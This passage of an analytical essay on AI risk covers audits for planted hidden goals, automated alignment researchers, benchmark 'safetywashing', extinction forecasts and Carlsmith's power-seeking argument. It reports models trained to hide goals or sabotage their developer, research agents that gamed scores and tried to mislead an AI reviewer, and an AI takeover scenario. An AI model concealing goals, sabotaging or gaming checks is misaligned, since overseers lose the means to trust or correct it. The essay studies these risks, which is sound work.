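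In Sheshadri and colleagues' test, sparse autoencoders gave the auditor little help on any type of model. Some other internal tools did better, particularly one that used a separately trained model to describe the activations in plain English. The internal tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned their behaviour from documents and learned to conceal it by simple imitation, but made almost no difference on models trained on conversations.

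This is a poor result for sparse autoencoders as an auditing tool, but it doesn't show that they found nothing useful. The researchers noticed that the auditor often used a tool too little, couldn't separate useful evidence from noise, or saw the evidence and didn't turn it into a guess. Haiku 4.5 was also a small model, and a stronger AI or a patient human expert might get more out of the same features.

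The 58.0% average also combines two very different results. The raw-text tool succeeded more than 80% of the time on models trained on documents. Since each type of model made up half the total, its success rate on models trained on conversations must have been only about 31%. An auditor who tested only the document-trained models would have thought the problem nearly solved.

### Is the test too artificial?

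Researchers planted these goals, and the auditor knew there was something to find. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) makes a related complaint about studies of scheming, in which an AI secretly pursues its own aims. It argues that many of these studies use elaborate fictional scenarios that seem designed to draw out bad behaviour. The results show what a model can do, but little about how often it would do so in ordinary use. *Scheming in the wild* (2026) accepts that the experiments are a poor match for real settings, but still considers the behaviour observed in them concerning.

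The complaint is weaker against audits, because an audit tests whether auditors can find a hidden goal, not how often models develop one. Similarly, customs officers test sniffer dogs by hiding drugs in a suitcase, which shows whether the dogs can smell drugs but not how many passengers are smugglers. Researchers have to plant the goal because otherwise they couldn't tell whether the auditor's guess was right. Incidents such as the one at Hugging Face in July 2026 are better evidence of what AI agents do when no one has planted a goal.

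A more serious problem is that a planted goal may be unusually easy or hard to find. *How to train your model organism* (Szablewski et al., 2026) found that interpretability results on deliberately built models depend strongly and unpredictably on how researchers trained them. The gap in AuditBench between models trained on documents and those trained on conversations supports this. A goal that developed over months of ordinary training might differ from both kinds of planted goal.

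Anthropic has also tested whether its auditors raise false alarms. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, gave a person and an automated auditor five models, three of which they had trained to sabotage the company. The auditors identified all three and didn't flag the two harmless ones. But the saboteurs had no training in concealment, and five models is a very small sample. A method that catches only half of all saboteurs would still catch all three one time in eight.

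Anthropic already uses such methods on its products. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, the company reports that one of its agents found seven of ten planted behaviours, and that it used the agents to assess Claude 4. This research has at least changed what one leading company does before a release, while most of the older theoretical work has had less practical effect.

### Automated safety researchers

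By August 2026, AI systems were doing some of the applied research themselves. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 ten problems to fix in small open models. These included sycophancy (flattering users by agreeing with their mistakes), deception, power seeking, and vulnerability to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training.

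Five agents worked on each problem in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each one read earlier research, proposed a training method and tried it for about 30 minutes on a single chip. The agents could see one another's results, but they couldn't train on benchmark data or copy answers from a stronger model. The researchers scored a method on three to five benchmarks, using the share of the possible improvement that it achieved:

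share closed = (new score − old score) / (1 − old score)

A model that goes from 0.6 to 0.8 has closed half the gap to a perfect score. The researchers combined these shares across benchmarks with a geometric mean, which multiplies them together and takes the root, so a method that leaves any one benchmark unimproved gets zero overall. They also rejected methods that significantly reduced a model's ability in maths, general knowledge or following instructions.

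For all ten problems, the top method also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen. Selected methods worked on models up to 4.7 times larger and mostly did well in Petri, an automated audit that puts models through difficult conversations. When the researchers had agents optimise a single benchmark, the improvement didn't carry over to new tests.

Chen and colleagues compared the agents with 28 people who had worked on AI safety for an average of 2.5 years. Each person had up to eight hours to develop an idea, and they submitted 30 ideas for seven of the problems. On all seven, the agents found a method that beat the best human idea, after an average of 6.4 hours. Starting the agents from a human idea didn't help them.

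The contest was uneven because the people couldn't test and revise their ideas, while the agents' winning score was the best of roughly 150 attempts and so benefited from luck. On three of the seven problems, every human idea scored zero, some because they failed the ability check. The researchers acknowledge that this isn't a direct comparison.

The agents were still much cheaper than people. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run and a person $150. Five agents working for 6.4 hours cost about $128, excluding the training chips, while one person's eight hours cost $1,200. If these figures hold up, a researcher who spends a year improving scores on known safety benchmarks will soon add very little that agents wouldn't have done anyway. People would still have to decide which failures matter and how to measure them, which depends partly on the kind of theorising that the movement's critics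 complain about.

The agents also cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts. Most often they resubmitted an unchanged model to get a higher score by chance, but some disguised training data that copied the format of a benchmark, or tried to mislead the AI that reviewed their proposals. A monitor caught these cases, and none became a reported result. The monitor may have missed others, and Chen and colleagues note that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

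In a smaller experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 produced training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. After training on about 2,400 of these examples, that version scored 65% on the Petri audit, compared with 72% for the released model. Sonnet 5 was only slightly weaker than the model it was helping to align, with the two at 156 and 158 on a common index of AI ability. The early version had also already received some alignment training, and Sonnet 5 was optimising for the same type of audit that produced the 65%.

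In its summary, *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*, Anthropic acknowledges that nobody tested whether the improvements survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. This gap matters because companies use a lot of such training to make models more capable. The study first appeared as *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The later title drops "reliably" and limits the claim to well-characterised failures, which fits the evidence better.

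### Would companies do it anyway?

Companies have commercial reasons to fix many of these problems, because customers don't want an assistant that invents facts, leaks private information or obeys instructions hidden in a web page. Safety researchers who work on such problems are therefore highly replaceable.

The argument is weaker for hidden goals. A model that conceals its goals may please customers until it acts on those goals, so a company gets little warning from its sales. Anthropic audits its models anyway, but the effective altruism movement helped Anthropic so much that Anthropic is a poor example of what an ordinary company would do.

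Some applied work may also make models more capable. The ability check in Chen and colleagues' study ruled out methods that made a model worse at maths or general knowledge, but it allowed methods that made it better. That is sensible for a company choosing a training method, though it doesn't address the worry that alignment research speeds up AI development.

### How "Safetywashing" measured the overlap

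Hendrycks and his colleagues tried to measure how much supposed progress in safety is really progress in general ability. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning. They put the scores in a table B, with a row for each model and a column for each test, and rescaled every column to have the same average and spread. They then used principal component analysis to find the weighting of the tests that best separates the models. The weights form a vector PC₁, and a model's capabilities score is its row of the table multiplied by those weights:

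capabilities score of model i = (B · PC₁)ᵢ

This single number captured about 71% of the variation between the chat models. Finally, the researchers ranked the models by capabilities score and by each safety benchmark, and calculated the Spearman correlation between the two rankings:

correlation = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Here n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. If two lists rank five models in the same order except that the last two swap places, Σd² is 2 and the correlation is 0.9, or 90%. Two typical ability tests had a 67.5% correlation with each other, so a safety benchmark with a similar figure may be little more than another ability test. The researchers counted correlations below 40% as low.

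| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long texts, used in research on supervising stronger AI | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Knowledge of everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating demographic groups equally | 33.2% |
| Human jailbreaks | Refusing harmful requests in disguise | −31.4% |
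| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful and power-seeking choices in text games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's opinion | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biology | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

Scores on around half of the safety benchmarks closely tracked general ability. A company could raise these scores by training a larger model and then present the result as progress on safety, which the researchers call safetywashing. They advise safety researchers to focus on problems that will remain as models grow, since companies will probably fix many of the others without trying.

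However, a high correlation across models doesn't show that a safety technique is useless. Ren and colleagues give the example of the Brier score, which measures how well a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy. Across language models, the score had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, so it mostly identified the more accurate models. But it can still be a fair way to compare two techniques on the same model. The automated researchers study held the model fixed, and several of its ten problems, including sycophancy and jailbreaks, belong to areas where the 2024 paper found that greater ability didn't help. The paper's models are now more than two years old, so some of the correlations may have changed.

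*Safetywashing* also calls alignment theory "a counterproductive paradigm" for guiding machine learning research, because plausible arguments often failed to predict which benchmarks would track ability. One forum reader replied to Hendrycks that bad benchmarks came from too little thought, because their makers had measured something vaguely related to alignment without first asking what they would learn if the score improved. Both points seem right. Arguments alone didn't reveal which benchmarks were redundant, but more careful thought might have kept people from building some of them.

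### What would count against existential risk

A low rate of sycophancy is welcome, but it is very weak evidence about whether a much more capable AI would seize power. Applied research would count against that risk only if it showed that dangerous hidden goals rarely develop or that developers would find them in time. Audits of planted goals can only provide evidence about detection, and current success rates are too low to be very reassuring.

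Suppose one in ten advanced models had a dangerous hidden goal, and an audit found such goals 58% of the time and never raised a false alarm. If a model passed, the chance that it had such a goal would fall from 10% to 0.042 / 0.942, or about 4.5%. With the 31% success rate on models trained on conversations, it would fall only to about 7%. An audit that caught 99% of such goals would reduce it to about 0.1%. The 58% and 31% rates come from tests in which the auditor knew there was something to find and had ten guesses.

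A model cleverer than its auditors might also behave differently during an audit. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), which Geoffrey Irving co-wrote, warns that AIs doing safety research could produce convincing work with errors that neither people nor other AIs notice, even if no AI is trying to deceive anyone. Developers would then release a misaligned model, sincerely believing they had made it safe. Benchmarks are a good defence against failures that are easy to score, but nobody has a reliable benchmark for a failure that researchers haven't thought of.

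Stronger evidence would come from a contest between two teams. One would plant goals in some of a company's most capable models, train those models to resist detection, and leave others unaltered. The second team would audit all of them without knowing which had planted goals. If the auditors found nearly all the planted goals over several generations of models, including goals planted before months of further training, and found nothing similar in the unaltered models, people who expect catastrophe should become less worried. Finding a dangerous hidden goal in an unaltered model would be a strong reason to worry more.

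## Forecasts of AI progress and of extinction

No experiment can yet show how likely an AI catastrophe is, so people often judge the movement's warnings by how well its members have predicted AI progress so far. The journalist Dylan Matthews once expected their predictions to be poor. Most of his conversations at a large effective altruism conference in 2015 were about AI. He then argued in Vox that speculation about a technology that didn't exist was distracting people who could do a great deal for the world's poor and for animals.

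In a 2026 post on the movement's forum, *The AI people have been right a lot*, he wrote that he had been wrong. He now works for Coefficient Giving, the movement's main funder, which is a reason to read him with some care.

### What Matthews took back

Matthews says his mistake was to dismiss the possibility that AI would improve quickly and transform society. He doesn't say he should have accepted anyone's estimate of the danger, and points out that the people he met in 2015 disagreed about it then and still do. He remains very sceptical of predictions that the economy will grow by 30% a year, and doesn't expect AI to run robot factories in the desert soon.

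He also no longer assumes that if AI were such a big deal, computer scientists, banks and insurers would already be preparing for it, and he no longer distrusts every argument that needs many imaginative steps. He now puts much more trust in the people who predicted transformative AI a decade ago, and singles out Ajeya Cotra and Peter Wildeford for their predictions about 2025.

Cotra and Wildeford did forecast well, coming third and 14th out of 421 people in a survey described in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* But Matthews chose them knowing their results, and one of Cotra's best-known earlier forecasts was much too slow. Her 2020 report on when transformative AI might arrive assumed that algorithms would become about 30% more efficient each year. The true figure was about 200%, according to a retrospective quoted in the comments on *Grading AI 2027's 2025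 Predictions*. Over five years, efficiency would grow 243-fold at 200% a year, compared with 3.7-fold at 30%.

One reader of Matthews's post had also expected AI to come to nothing, and admitted he was wrong. But he argued that the movement could be right about AI progress and still have done nothing to reduce the risk. He said that films like *The Terminator* had already made hostile superintelligence a familiar idea, and that companies that want reliable products would have done much of the safety research anyway.

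A defender listed achievements in reply, including better-staffed government safety institutes, independent testing organisations and training programmes. Another reader objected that these steps might reduce the risk, but the sceptic had asked for evidence that it had fallen. The defender partly agreed, but said AI had not yet been powerful enough to cause a disaster, so nobody could have prevented one. That is a reasonable excuse for the missing evidence, but Matthews's retraction doesn't show that the risk has fallen either, because it concerns only how fast AI improved.

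### Four months of argument

The most thorough attempt to compare forecasts of extinction was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. About half of the 169 participants were superforecasters, people with an excellent record in earlier forecasting contests. The rest were experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics and other dangers. *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* notes that the superforecasters had earned their record on short-term questions.

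Participants first made forecasts alone, then joined online groups made up only of superforecasters or only of experts. In the third of four stages, the organisers merged each superforecaster group with an expert group. Members of the merged groups debated the questions again and submitted new forecasts. Most participants spent dozens of hours on this, according to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023). The organisers rewarded accurate forecasts, and they also rewarded written arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate (*Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*).

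The median superforecaster put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at about 0.4%, and the median AI expert put it at about 3%. For a catastrophe in which AI kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years, the superforecasters' estimate was 2.1% and the experts' was 12%. A forum comment mistakenly gives the 2.1% as the experts' estimate for extinction.

*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither side had materially changed the other's views after four months. This is odd if both sides were simply weighing evidence. Someone who hears the best arguments of well-informed people who disagree should usually move at least partway towards their view.

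Neither estimate fits the most confident positions in the debate. Even a 0.4% chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 32 million expected deaths, so a superforecaster could consistently support a lot of work on AI risk. But 3% is far below the 25% median at the 2026 summit of safety leaders, although that question also covered other causes of extinction and permanent loss of control.

### The first results

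The tournament also included questions about the near future, partly to find out whether people who forecast those events well had different views on extinction. When the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* was published, the answers to 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known, including four about AI's performance on difficult tests.

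| What AI achieved | Probability superforecasters gave it | Probability experts gave it |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Score on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

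The experts did better on all four results, though they too gave each one less than a 50% chance. On the Olympiad alone, their probability was a little under four times the superforecasters'. The four results weren't independent, since the same general improvement in language models was behind them all. If they had been, the experts' probability for all four together would have been about 65 times the superforecasters', but their real advantage was much smaller.

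Experts also expected faster progress than superforecasters did on climate technology, but there they were less accurate. The median expert thought hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the median superforecaster said $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while experts had expected 0.60 million and superforecasters 0.32 million. Perhaps the AI experts understood their field unusually well. But experts may also tend to expect fast progress in whatever they study, and those in AI may have been more accurate only because their field did progress quickly.

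Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both easily beat a sample of educated members of the public, but the typical individual forecaster did worse than simple rules that continued the current trend or assumed no change. Such rules do well on unlikely events and slow-moving quantities, which many of the questions were about. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than the typical individual's, but it still didn't clearly beat the trend rule.

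The researchers then compared each person's accuracy with that person's estimates of long-term risk, including extinction. The correlations were all close to zero. People who thought AI might well kill everyone had predicted the next three years about as accurately as people who thought this almost impossible.

Only a few of the questions were about AI, and the participants didn't differ much in accuracy, so the tournament could have missed a real link between accuracy and worry. But its results don't support the claim that the best forecasters are the most worried or the claim that they are the least worried.

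### A panel that fell behind

The institute now surveys a panel of AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters every month. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers answers from April and May 2026. Under the panel's demanding definition of AGI, an AI system has to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, for no more than five times the cost of a person.

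The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree such a system existed before 2100. Assuming that happened, the median expert gave a 50% chance that it would happen by 2050, and the median superforecaster gave the same chance by 2047. The expert figures imply a chance of about 40% by 2050 (0.8 × 0.5).

The question asks when panellists will agree that AGI exists, which might be years after it arrives. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* criticises the institute for treating forecasts of what the panel will say as forecasts of events. One reader replied that researchers often ask people about others' opinions to get more honest answers. That may justify the question, but the institute should still report exactly what it asked.

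The panel has been too cautious about the near future. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, measures how long a software task a model can complete with an 80% success rate, based on the time a skilled person would need for the task. When the survey opened on 20 April, the record was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, which reached 3.1 hours. In under three weeks, the record had risen by more than four-fifths of what the median expert expected for the rest of the year.

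The superforecasters, who did not change their minds during a debate, have since done so as results came in, at least about AI progress. In 2022 they expected slower progress than the experts did. They now expect AI to handle eight-hour tasks at METR's 80% standard by 2028, two years earlier than the experts expect. Over nine months they also raised their estimate of AI's effect on society by 2040 about twice as much as the experts did.

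### A scenario that ran ahead

The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, made the opposite mistake. In April 2025 it published "AI 2027", a detailed story in which a fictional company called OpenBrain automates programming early in 2027 and develops superintelligence by the end of that year. Many people treated the story as an example of the movement's worst fears, but it also contained predictions precise enough to check.

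The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that, on measurable quantities, AI had progressed at about 65% of the predicted pace. At that rate, the first 21 months of the AI 2027 scenario would take about 32 months, and the leap to superintelligence would begin in late 2027 and end in mid-2029. The project's researchers expected it to take somewhat longer because they thought growth in computing power would slow.

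One of the least accurate forecasts was for SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark made from real software problems. In the story, the best score rose from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the actual best score was only 74.5%. Flaws in the benchmark may partly explain the gap. OpenAI later examined 138 problems that models often failed and found faulty tests in at least 59.4% of them, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*.

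AI 2027 also overestimated how much AI was speeding up programmers in early 2025. The AI Futures Project has explained that METR hadn't yet published its randomised trial, in which experienced developers took longer when they could use AI tools. AI 2027 slightly underestimated revenue, predicting that the leading company would reach an annualised $18 billion, while OpenAI reached about $20 billion.

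The group also admitted an error in a graph it published alongside the story. METR's measurements were advancing at 0.66 times the pace on that graph, but at 1.04 times the pace the group's model should have given. A defender could cite the second figure, but a critic has a better case for citing the first, because readers saw the faulty graph.

In August 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) raised the overall grade to between 70% and 90%. Part of the improvement may come from no longer counting a bad miss, because the authors had by then dropped some older predictions, including the benchmark scores for mid-2025. The update also listed new failures, including the story's prediction that China would merge its AI projects into one national effort by mid-2026. The largest error was about public opinion, since the survey they used showed no rise in the share of people who consider AI an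 important issue.

Epoch AI's survey found a similar mixture among people who mostly shared the movement's worries. Three-quarters of the 421 respondents thought there was more than a 10% chance that human-level AI would lead to something "extremely bad", such as extinction. At the end of 2024 and in early 2025, they predicted the state of AI at the end of 2025.

| Measure | Median forecast | Result |
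|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research tasks, human experts = 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath (very hard maths) | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 62% | 82% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's most important problem | 2% | about 0.6% |

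They also gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons to "high", which it did. They underestimated AI revenue by almost half, which people prone to exaggerate everything about AI wouldn't have done. But they overestimated public concern about AI, as "AI 2027" did, perhaps because they spent so much time with people who were concerned.

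### From progress to catastrophe

A forecast of catastrophe needs at least two judgements, which multiply:

P(catastrophe) = P(powerful AI) × P(catastrophe, if there is powerful AI)

Suppose someone thinks powerful AI has a 50% chance of arriving this century and, if it arrives, a 2% chance of killing everyone. Their estimate of the risk of extinction from AI is then 1%. If several years of startling progress lead them to raise the chance of arrival to 95%, their estimate rises to 1.9%. Further progress can't push it above 2% unless they also raise the chance that powerful AI would kill everyone.

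Judging by the panel's figures, most of the disagreement now seems to be about how likely catastrophe is if AGI is developed. The median panellist already gives AGI an 80% chance before 2100, so complete certainty would multiply their estimate of catastrophe by only 1.25, far too little to close an eightfold gap.

Faster progress could also raise the probability of extinction, because it leaves less time to learn how to control AI systems. Matthews can reasonably say that people who saw the importance of AI in 2015, when the evidence was thin, deserve to be heard on other difficult questions about it. But the extinction estimate depends on a long argument about what goals AI systems would have and whether people could stop them, and someone can be right about the speed of progress without being right about either.

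Claims about alignment are much harder to score than forecasts of AI progress. One commenter on *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* observed that they can't be tested until something goes seriously wrong, whereas anyone can look up a benchmark result or a company's revenue.

Waiting until 2100 won't do much to show which group was right about extinction either. If AI has killed everyone by then, nobody will be left to compare the forecasts. If it hasn't, the evidence will favour the superforecasters by a factor of only 1.03, because they gave that outcome a probability of 99.6% and the experts gave it 97%. The Olympiad question, which took three years to settle, separated the two groups far more clearly.

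### Confirmation and deference

Sceptics have an explanation for why the believers in the tournament didn't change their minds. Karger and colleagues suggest that participants looked for evidence that confirmed their views, and did so more freely when they were unlikely to get embarrassing feedback. Consistent with this, the people most worried about AI made particularly extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years. They also overestimated how worried other participants were about the long-term risk, as people might if most of their friends agreed with them.

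One critic on the movement's forum goes further, arguing that experts consistently overestimate dangers in their own field and that forecasts more than ten years ahead are almost useless for policy. Another critic there blames LessWrong, the rationalist forum, for teaching effective altruists to distrust universities and journalists and defer to Yudkowsky instead.

The short-term record disproves only the crude version of this case, in which believers exaggerate whatever AI is about to do. It isn't evidence against the explanation in Karger and colleagues, which predicts sensible short-term forecasts and unreliable long-term ones. A believer's excellent record of forecasting benchmark results therefore doesn't rebut the careful sceptics, who never claimed that believers exaggerate short-term progress.

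But the same explanation could apply to the superforecasters, who didn't change their views either and who had been more wrong about AI benchmarks. Believers' long-term forecasts might also look extreme because they don't expect dangerous systems to exist until then. Someone who thinks AI will be harmless until 2035 and very dangerous afterwards should give ordinary forecasts for 2025 and alarming ones for 2100.

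The AI Futures Project has changed its forecasts in both directions, which counts a little against the idea that its members notice only evidence that suits them. During 2025 they moved their expected dates later. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that in April 2026 one member, Daniel Kokotajlo, moved his median date for fully automated programming earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028.

There is also direct evidence that Kokotajlo deferred to others, but doing so made his forecast less dramatic. To predict that date, he needed to know how quickly AI's boost to programmers was growing. Surveys of Anthropic's staff suggested that it doubled about every three and a half months. He used five months, partly in deference to two researchers he respects, who thought growth was slower.

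It also means that his forecast and theirs count as less than two independent opinions. Similarly, Kokotajlo was struck that three different methods gave him nearly the same date, but he had chosen the inputs to all three himself. The authors say they tried not to look at the results while choosing inputs, but admit they may have been subconsciously biased.

The movement's leaders didn't simply copy their views on AI from Yudkowsky's circle. In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), MacAskill wrote that AGI might be more than 50 years away, when many LessWrong members considered 20 years a long timeline. One forum member who was in Oxford when the movement began thinks its founders got their interest in AI from Bostrom, who worked down the corridor. If so, the influence still came from a very small group, but some of that group's conclusions went through peer review at philosophy journals that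 reject about nine papers in ten.

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that the AI experts who knew least about the main ideas in AI safety were the least worried about catastrophe. Believers may conclude that the arguments persuade people who understand them, but sceptics can reply that people who already find the arguments frightening are more likely to learn them. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to teach the ideas to a random sample of experts and see whether their estimates of the risk rose.

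The tournament's next questions come due in 2030. One is whether Bostrom will have said by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts gave it 9%. The institute can then also check whether forecasters' accuracy over eight years, rather than three, is related to their views on extinction.

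## The dispute over AI as a normal technology

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Joseph Carlsmith (2021) divided the case for an accidental AI takeover into six premises and gave each one a probability. He did this to help people who disagree about the chance of an AI catastrophe see which step of the argument divides them. Carlsmith worked at Open Philanthropy, and his report is the movement's most explicit version of the argument.

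### Six premises

The argument is about AI systems with three properties. They outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, hacking or persuasion. They make and carry out plans. They model the world well enough to predict how gaining power over people would affect those plans. Carlsmith calls them APS systems, for "advanced, planning, strategically aware".

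Power helps with almost any goal, so an APS system whose goal differs from what its makers intended may have a reason to seek power. That would make it harder to deal with than an industrial accident, even one as difficult to clean up as nuclear contamination, because the system might try to stop people from correcting it.

Each probability below is conditional on the earlier premises being true. The last column shows what the total would be if that row's premise alone were certain.

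| Premise (by 2070) | Carlsmith's probability | Total if certain |
|---|---|---|
| 1. People can build APS systems at a reasonable cost | 65% | 7.9% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 6.4% |
| 3. Safe ones are much harder to build than ones that would seek power but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 12.8% |
| 4. Some deployed systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 7.9% |
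| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 12.8% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.4% |

The total is the product of the six:

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.051, or about 5%

Carlsmith thought he should add a percentage point or two for takeovers that don't fit all six premises. In a note added in May 2022, he said his estimate had risen to more than 10% but gave no new figures for the separate premises.

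Changes to premises 3 and 5 could alter the total probability the most. On premise 3, Carlsmith worried that developers can reward a model for behaving well but can't directly choose its goals. He still thought that training hard against visible power-seeking might help a lot, and that tests would expose many problems unless the system was actively deceiving its makers. On premise 5, he noted that a trillion dollars of damage is about six Hurricane Katrinas, far short of the end of human control. Governments might respond by banning the systems involved, much as the United States and other countries cut back on nuclear power after accidents.

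Setting both premises to 80% raises the total to 21%, and setting both to 20% lowers it to 1.3%. Raising both to 56% is enough to reach Carlsmith's later figure of 10%. When he tried low and high values for all the premises, the total ranged from about 1% to about 40%. His best guess varied between 1% and 10%, depending partly on his mood.

### Does a longer argument mean a lower risk?

Sceptics often object that the fear of AI rests on a long chain of assumptions, which can be unlikely as a whole even if each one sounds convincing. If each of six assumptions has an 80% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all six are true is about 26%.

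Writing out the steps is a good defence against overestimating the chance that something dramatic will happen. In the comments on *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, one participant said that the better forecasters often split questions up for this reason. Carlsmith shared some of the sceptics' unease, because his own account felt to him like "a very specific way things could go" and he expected most such visions of the future to be wrong.

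Splitting an event into steps can also make it seem less likely than it is, an error Yudkowsky has called the "multiple stage fallacy". People hesitate to give any step a probability close to 100%, so each extra step lowers the combined probability. Someone who never gives a step more than 90% can't reach a combined probability above about 53% for six steps or 12% for twenty, however strong the evidence is.

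It is also hard to fully imagine that the earlier premises have come true. The estimate for premise 5 assumes that AI systems have already done a trillion dollars of damage despite warnings and everyone's efforts to prevent it. That would be evidence that people are bad at controlling them. Someone who fully accounted for this might raise the probability of premise 5 from 40% to 70%, which would bring the total to 9%.

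Rob Bensinger, commenting on Carlsmith's draft, pointed out that a 5% risk means 95% confidence that no such catastrophe will happen by 2070. He thought this was far too confident, because the world already seemed to him to be heading for catastrophe unless something surprising prevented it. Carlsmith replied that his premises covered most of what worried him. He doubted that takeovers in which one of the premises was false made up more than half the risk. If they made up half, his total would double to about 10%.

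Eli Lifland, now at the AI Futures Project, complains in *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* that the report is about avoiding a catastrophe, when people should be asking how to reach a state in which one is extremely unlikely. Framed that way, the optimists' argument may depend on more steps than the pessimists'. Suppose survival requires researchers to solve alignment, every leading developer to use the solution, and governments to keep it that way. If each step has an 80% chance given the ones before, the chance of all three is only 51%.

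Carlsmith also tried a version with three premises, which gave 65% × 35% × 20%, or 4.6%. This is close to his first answer, but he admitted that he had got used to thinking in terms of the original six. Neither objection shows what the right number is. The six premises are more useful for finding out where people disagree than for estimating the risk at 5%.

### The case for a normal technology

In 2025 the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor set out a very different view in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, so they expect AI to have large effects. They also expect it to keep getting more capable. But they think people can limit how much power any AI system gets, however capable it is, and will have decades to learn how.

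"AI as Normal Technology" bases its timescale on three separate steps: inventing an AI method, building products with it, and getting people to adopt them. Electricity did little for productivity for nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first power station, because factory owners first had to redesign their buildings around production lines and change how they organised their workers.

Adoption is slower still where mistakes are dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor looked at about 50 uses of software that makes decisions about people by predicting their behaviour, such as whether they will commit a crime. Most used simple statistical methods that were decades old. Epic, a medical software company, built a more complex tool to predict sepsis. It did well in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics,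 which doesn't help a doctor who hasn't noticed the infection.

"AI as Normal Technology" argues that there are limits to how fast AI can learn. AlphaZero, a chess program, taught itself the game in hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars took more than two decades because developers had to make each stage reasonably safe before collecting more data on real roads. Progress in medicine and economic policy may be slow for a similar reason, since some of the knowledge can come only from experiments on people. Exam scores are a poor guide to AI's practical abilities. GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10% on the American bar exam, but that test rewards memorised law much more than the judgement lawyers need.

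Accidents are then a problem for ordinary safety engineering. Companies can give a system only the access it needs, monitor it, and have it shut down automatically when it crosses a limit. If someone told a robot to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible and it stole them, its owner would switch it off long before anyone let it run a factory.

Competition may tempt companies to skimp on safety, but Narayanan and Kapoor regard this as an old problem that regulators know how to handle. Steamboat, mining and meatpacking companies once had similar races to the bottom. Among self-driving car companies, the cautious Waymo has done better than Cruise, which lost its licence. Narayanan and Kapoor give social media as a counterexample, because regulators acted slowly and researchers still disagree about what harm the companies caused. The two also leave out military AI, which is a large gap in an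 argument about races to the bottom.

### The reply, thesis by thesis

Scott Alexander, who co-wrote "AI 2027", disputes six of the essay's claims in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project's reply. He rejects the claim that adoption will be slow, arguing that the least cautious people set the pace. His example is Grok, the chatbot on Musk's social network, which called itself "MechaHitler" for hours after an untested update just before he began writing. The company took it down briefly, and millions of people then went back to asking it questions. He also cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions.

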